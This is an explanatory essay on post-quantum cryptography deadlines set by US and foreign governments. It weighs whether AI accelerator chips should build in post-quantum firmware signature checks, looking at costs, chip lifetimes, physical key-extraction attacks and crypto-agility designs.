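President Trump signed Executive Order 14412, *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (White House, 2026), on 22 June 2026. Many reports number it 14409, as does *Securing Global Dominance*, the Department of War's announcement of its own post-quantum plan. The order covers civilian agencies' "high-value assets" and "high-impact systems", meaning those where a breach could do severe damage. Agencies must switch these to post-quantum key establishment by the end of 2030 and to post-quantum signatures by the end of 2031. The order binds agencies only as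 far as their funding allows, and it gives outsiders no right to enforce it in court.

*Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Vought, 2026), the White House budget office's instructions to agencies, allows until 2035 for the remaining civilian systems, although some news reports describe 2030 as the deadline for the whole federal government. It also requires agencies to move device attestation to post-quantum algorithms so that attackers can't impersonate devices. The memo mentions the security chips in ordinary computers but not AI accelerators, though the reasoning applies to both.

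National security systems, which handle classified and military work, have separate rules. In October 2026, the NSA said that new commercial equipment for these systems must be able to support quantum-resistant algorithms from 2027. By 2030, operators must phase out older systems that can't support them. Mondaq's *Migrating from traditional algorithms to post quantum cryptography* gives 2035 as the deadline for all national security systems to be quantum-resistant.

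The Department of War wants to finish sooner. Its *Post Quantum Cryptography Strategy* (2026) requires all its systems to support post-quantum cryptography or leave service by the end of 2030, and to use it by the end of 2031, with some exceptions. The department won't count a system as fully post-quantum if only the encryption has changed and the signatures haven't.

NIST's dates come from a November 2024 draft, which proposed deprecating the weaker versions of the older algorithms, including RSA-2048, after 2030 and disallowing all RSA and elliptic-curve schemes after 2035. The 2030 deprecation would not apply to RSA-3072 or P-384. NIST plans to re-evaluate the older algorithms, which could change these dates.

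Outside the US, most governments have published guidance instead of laws. The UK's deadline for the most urgent work, 1 January 2031, did not change after the NSA's December warning (KBY Technologies, *NCSC Post-Quantum Cryptography Advice*, 2026). Australia has the earliest general deadline, and its agencies joined the December calls for faster adoption (Kovacs, *Governments, Tech Giants Urge Faster Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, 2026).

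| Source of the rule | Who or what it covers | Dates | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14412 | Civilian high-value assets and high-impact systems | Key establishment by end of 2030, signatures by end of 2031 | Binding on agencies |
| US budget office memo | Remaining civilian federal systems | 2035 | Binding, with allowance for risk and available products |
| US national security policy | Classified and military systems | Capable new equipment from 2027, legacy systems out by 2030, all systems by 2035 | Binding on operators |
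| US Department of War | All the department's systems | Support by end of 2030, use by end of 2031 | Binding, with exceptions |
| Planned US contractor rule | "Covered contractors" | End of 2030 | Proposal due by 19 December 2026 |
| NIST's 2024 draft | Users of NIST standards | RSA-2048 and similar deprecated after 2030, all RSA and elliptic curves disallowed after 2035 | Binds federal agencies through NIST's standards, voluntary for others |
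| UK | Large organisations and critical systems | Plans by 2028, most urgent work by start of 2031, the rest by 2035 | Guidance |
| EU | Member states | First steps by end of 2026, high-risk uses by end of 2030, as many others as feasible by 2035 | Recommendation |
| Australia | Government agencies and others that follow its security manual | Plan by end of 2026, start by end of 2028, finish by end of 2030 | Required of agencies, guidance for others |
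| G7 | Financial firms | Critical systems in 2030–2032, the rest by 2035 | Non-binding |
| China | – | No deadline found | Standards in preparation |

### Which rules reach a commercial AI chip?

Suppose NVIDIA sells the same GPU model to a military customer and a civilian agency. The military customer runs a classified system and, from 2027, has to buy equipment that supports quantum-resistant cryptography. NVIDIA's newest GPUs don't appear to qualify, so the military customer may need an exception. The civilian agency runs a high-impact system and has until the end of 2031 to replace the signatures that system relies on.

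The third is a company with federal contracts. The order directs the council that writes federal purchasing rules to propose one requiring "covered contractors" to follow NIST's standards, including the post-quantum ones, by the end of 2030. It doesn't define that term or specify whether the rule would extend to the code inside a contractor's GPUs or only to the contractor's own networks and software. In July 2025, the Pentagon awarded contracts to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, so a broad rule could cover much of the industry. The law firm Skadden expects the requirement to spread through government suppliers to a wider part of the US economy by 2030 (*New executive orders and government strategy*, 2026).

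The fourth customer is a private AI company with no government work. None of the US rules in the table covers its GPUs. For a company in Europe, the EU's roadmap recommends, but does not require, quantum-safe firmware upgrades by default by the end of 2030. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, due to apply in full from December 2027, requires makers of many digital products to provide state-of-the-art protection, but it does not name any post-quantum algorithm.

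The military's rules may also protect other customers, because designing a separate chip for the military would cost far more than putting the same start-up code in every chip. The Pentagon is counting on this kind of overlap, since its plan for ordinary equipment depends largely on companies adopting NIST's algorithms in their commercial products.

### What the NSA advised in December

On 2 December 2026, the NSA told operators and suppliers of national security systems to speed up immediately, citing the discoveries that AI companies had disclosed to the government. gHale (2026), in *Push to Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, lists the advisory's six steps:

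1. Find out where the organisation uses cryptography.
2. Move web-type connections to TLS 1.3 with approved settings.
3. Set up post-quantum certificate authorities and roots of trust.
4. Replace or reconfigure certificates and code signing.
5. Update software and firmware so that they can use the new algorithms.
6. Decide what to do about systems that can't be upgraded, and monitor them for weak cryptography.

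The NSA gives priority to firmware signatures and hardware roots of trust. It warns that buyers who leave out quantum-resistant protection may face "costly hardware replacement" and tells them to write its approved algorithms into their purchase requirements.

For systems that can't switch yet, the advisory accepts stopgaps. As Valsorda quotes it, new root keys should use at least P-384 or RSA with about 3,000 bits, and some older systems may still need RSA-2048. The keys in NVIDIA's GPUs are probably about this long already, so they would qualify as a stopgap. But a quantum attacker would need only a somewhat larger machine to break longer keys of the same kind. The Pentagon's strategy doesn't accept such keys as quantum-resistant, and it calls for systems that depend on them and can't be updated to be replaced by the end of 2030.

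The advisory's use of the word "immediate" puzzled some readers. *What Does the NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Memo Mean?* (2026), from the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, points out that the six steps would take months to years and that some have to follow others. For example, an operator can't issue new certificates before setting up the authority that signs them. The think tank reads "immediate" as an instruction to start right away, because trying to finish right away would cause outages.

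It also found a shortage of approved products. By September 2026, only 16 post-quantum implementations had passed FIPS 140-3, the current version of the government's tests. The executive order gives NIST until 19 December to speed up the process.

Most organisations have barely started moving their certificates to post-quantum cryptography. Shachar Hirshberg, who runs the security company Artemis, told gHale that 95% of its customers' certificates still use RSA-2048 and none are post-quantum.

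Eight technology companies, including Anthropic, backed the government's call in a two-sentence statement. They support moving to NIST's algorithms "as soon as possible" and promise to help, but they set no deadline and don't mention hardware. The signers include Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which design their own AI chips, but not NVIDIA or AMD. The NSA and two other agencies said the same day that the government was bringing AI developers together with "semiconductor designers and manufacturers", so talks with chipmakers may already be under way.

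### How long a missed design lasts

The argument for acting early starts with timing, because an AI chip takes several years to design and may then serve for many more.

Suppose a chipmaker finishes a design in mid-2027 without a post-quantum firmware check and sells the chip at a steady rate from mid-2028 to mid-2030. The table shows the share of those chips that would still be running when a CRQC appeared.

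| CRQC exists from | 3 years of service | 6 years of service | 10 years of service |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2030 | All | All | All |
| End of 2032 | 25% | All | All |
| End of 2035 | None | 25% | All |
| End of 2040 | None | None | None |

The first column partly supports the objection that owners replace AI accelerators quickly. If every owner scrapped the chips after three years and a CRQC arrived in 2035, the missing check would do no harm. But the chipmaker has to decide in 2027, without knowing when a CRQC will arrive or how long buyers will keep their chips.

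Old chips also supply a shrinking share of the world's AI computing power. If the total keeps doubling every year, chips that supplied half of it in mid-2030 would supply only about 1% by the end of 2035. Forged firmware on those chips would hardly threaten a limit on very large training runs, but it would still threaten a hospital or small company that runs a private model on rented old hardware.

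### What it costs now and later

The circuits for post-quantum signatures take up a tiny part of an AI chip, so engineering and testing would probably cost more than the silicon. A deliberately high guess for that work is $50 million, given that Caliptra's design is free to use. That comes to $5 per chip over 10 million chips, compared with about $25,000 for a Hopper GPU.

Suppose replacing a chip early would lose its owner $5,000 of remaining value. The $5 is then worth spending if more than one chip in 1,000 would otherwise need early replacement. With a 20% chance of a CRQC during the chips' service, the check breaks even if the CRQC's arrival would force owners to replace one chip in 200. With a 5% chance, the break-even point is one in 50. Many private owners who trust everyone with access to their machines would never replace a chip for this reason, but cloud providers that promise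 confidential computing might have to replace whole data centres. The calculation also leaves out the cost of stolen weights.

Keenan Skelly, who runs the security company Divergent Labs, made a similar argument about equipment in general after the NSA's advisory. Skelly told gHale that organisations can't patch devices whose cryptography "was set at the factory" and mostly haven't budgeted to replace them.

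Delaying a chip's launch costs more than adding the circuits for a post-quantum check. In the quarter that ended in October 2025, NVIDIA's data-centre business earned about $51 billion, or nearly $4 billion a week. If adding the check late in a design delayed a launch by one week and NVIDIA permanently lost 5% of that week's sales, it would lose about $200 million, four times the assumed engineering cost. A chipmaker should therefore add the check at the start of a design and not hold up a chip that is about to go into production.

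### Physical attacks and firmware flaws

Physical attacks and software flaws are already practical, while nobody is known to have a CRQC. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix demonstrated TEE.fail, an attack that uses less than $1,000 of equipment. They placed a probe between a server's memory and its processor, recorded the traffic and extracted keys that sign attestation reports. ML-DSA would not have stopped this attack or the software attack on AMD's Milan processors.

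This objection is right that key extraction is the more immediate danger for someone who rents a GPU from a dishonest operator. The operator needs only one working key to steal a model, and a $1,000 extraction attack is much cheaper than a quantum computer. A chipmaker that could fund only one defense should protect its keys against extraction.

Forging the manufacturer's signature would make large-scale evasion much easier. If disabling a licence check by hand took one hour per chip, tampering with 10 million chips would take 5,000 people a year. An attacker who can forge the signature could instead send the same file to every chip.

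The two kinds of work also have different deadlines. The manufacturer can fix most firmware flaws after it sells the chip, but it must choose the algorithm in the read-only code before production. The post-quantum check may therefore need to come earlier, even if fixing flaws is more important.

### New schemes and unfinished governance

Another objection is that the new algorithms are too young to build into silicon. This is a serious concern for ML-DSA, given the recent doubts about structured lattices, but a weak one for hash-based signatures. Ralph Merkle described hash-based signatures in the late 1970s, about when RSA appeared, and NIST approved two such schemes, LMS and XMSS, in 2020.

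Requiring signatures from both an old and a new scheme, as Caliptra does, also reduces the risk. If each scheme had a 10% chance of failing during the chip's life and the failures were independent, the chance of both failing would be 1%. The real chances are unknown, but requiring a second signature can't make forgery easier as long as the check is sound.

Adding new signature-checking code to a chip's read-only memory can make the chip less reliable. If the code wrongly rejects a valid signature, the chip won't start, and the manufacturer can't repair the code. Testing can find most such faults. Code that wrongly rejected one valid signature in 10,000 would fail about 100 times in a million tests. Rare faults that depend on voltage or temperature are harder to find, which is a good reason to reuse a circuit that has already worked in another chip.

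The last objection is that there are few governance mechanisms a forged signature could defeat. NVIDIA's location software covers only a small share of its GPUs, and no country appears to require operating licences for AI chips. Designing special hardware for such schemes now could waste money, because nobody knows what the rules will be.

A firmware check is a safer investment because secure boot protects owners from malicious firmware whether or not governments regulate the chips. Every mechanism that runs in firmware would also depend on secure boot. If Congress passes the Chip Security Act and the Commerce Department takes a year or two to write the rules, those rules would apply to chips that companies are designing now.

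### A required check or room to upgrade

Governments and security experts often ask for crypto-agility, the ability to change algorithms without replacing a system. NCSC's *Cryptographic agility* (2026) explains the need for it by noting that cryptography "is developing more quickly than we are used to". For Otto, the December warnings made agility a better measure of readiness than faith in any single algorithm. In a chip, agility can mean very different things:

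| Design | What the manufacturer can secure after sale | If RSA and elliptic curves break |
|---|---|---|
| Old firmware check, with spare memory | Attestation and licences, but not start-up | Attackers can load forged firmware |
| Post-quantum check built in but switched off | Start-up, by setting a fuse in each chip before the break | Chips with the fuse set keep rejecting forged firmware |
| Post-quantum check always required | No change needed | All the chips keep rejecting forged firmware |

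A chip with spare memory and processing power can move its attestation from P-384 to ML-DSA, and later to another signature scheme if lattice-based cryptography proves weak. But forged firmware could undo any of these upgrades.

A built-in check that stays off at first takes nearly as much circuitry as a required one. The manufacturer can leave it off if someone finds a fault, but otherwise somebody has to reach every chip in time to turn it on. If the manufacturer sets the fuse that enables the check in 95% of 10 million chips, the other 500,000 remain open to forged firmware, probably including many smuggled ones. A required check is therefore better for export controls and other rules that some owners want to evade.

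US policy allows hardware to support post-quantum cryptography before using it. The 2027 rule for national security systems requires new equipment to be "capable of supporting" the new algorithms, so equipment might comply even if its post-quantum check is switched off. The Pentagon's strategy leaves a year between supporting post-quantum cryptography and using it.

Skelly advises buyers to ask every supplier in writing for its post-quantum plans. A buyer of AI chips should also ask whether the read-only code already checks a post-quantum signature and whether anyone can switch that check off, because a supplier could describe all three designs as "post-quantum ready".
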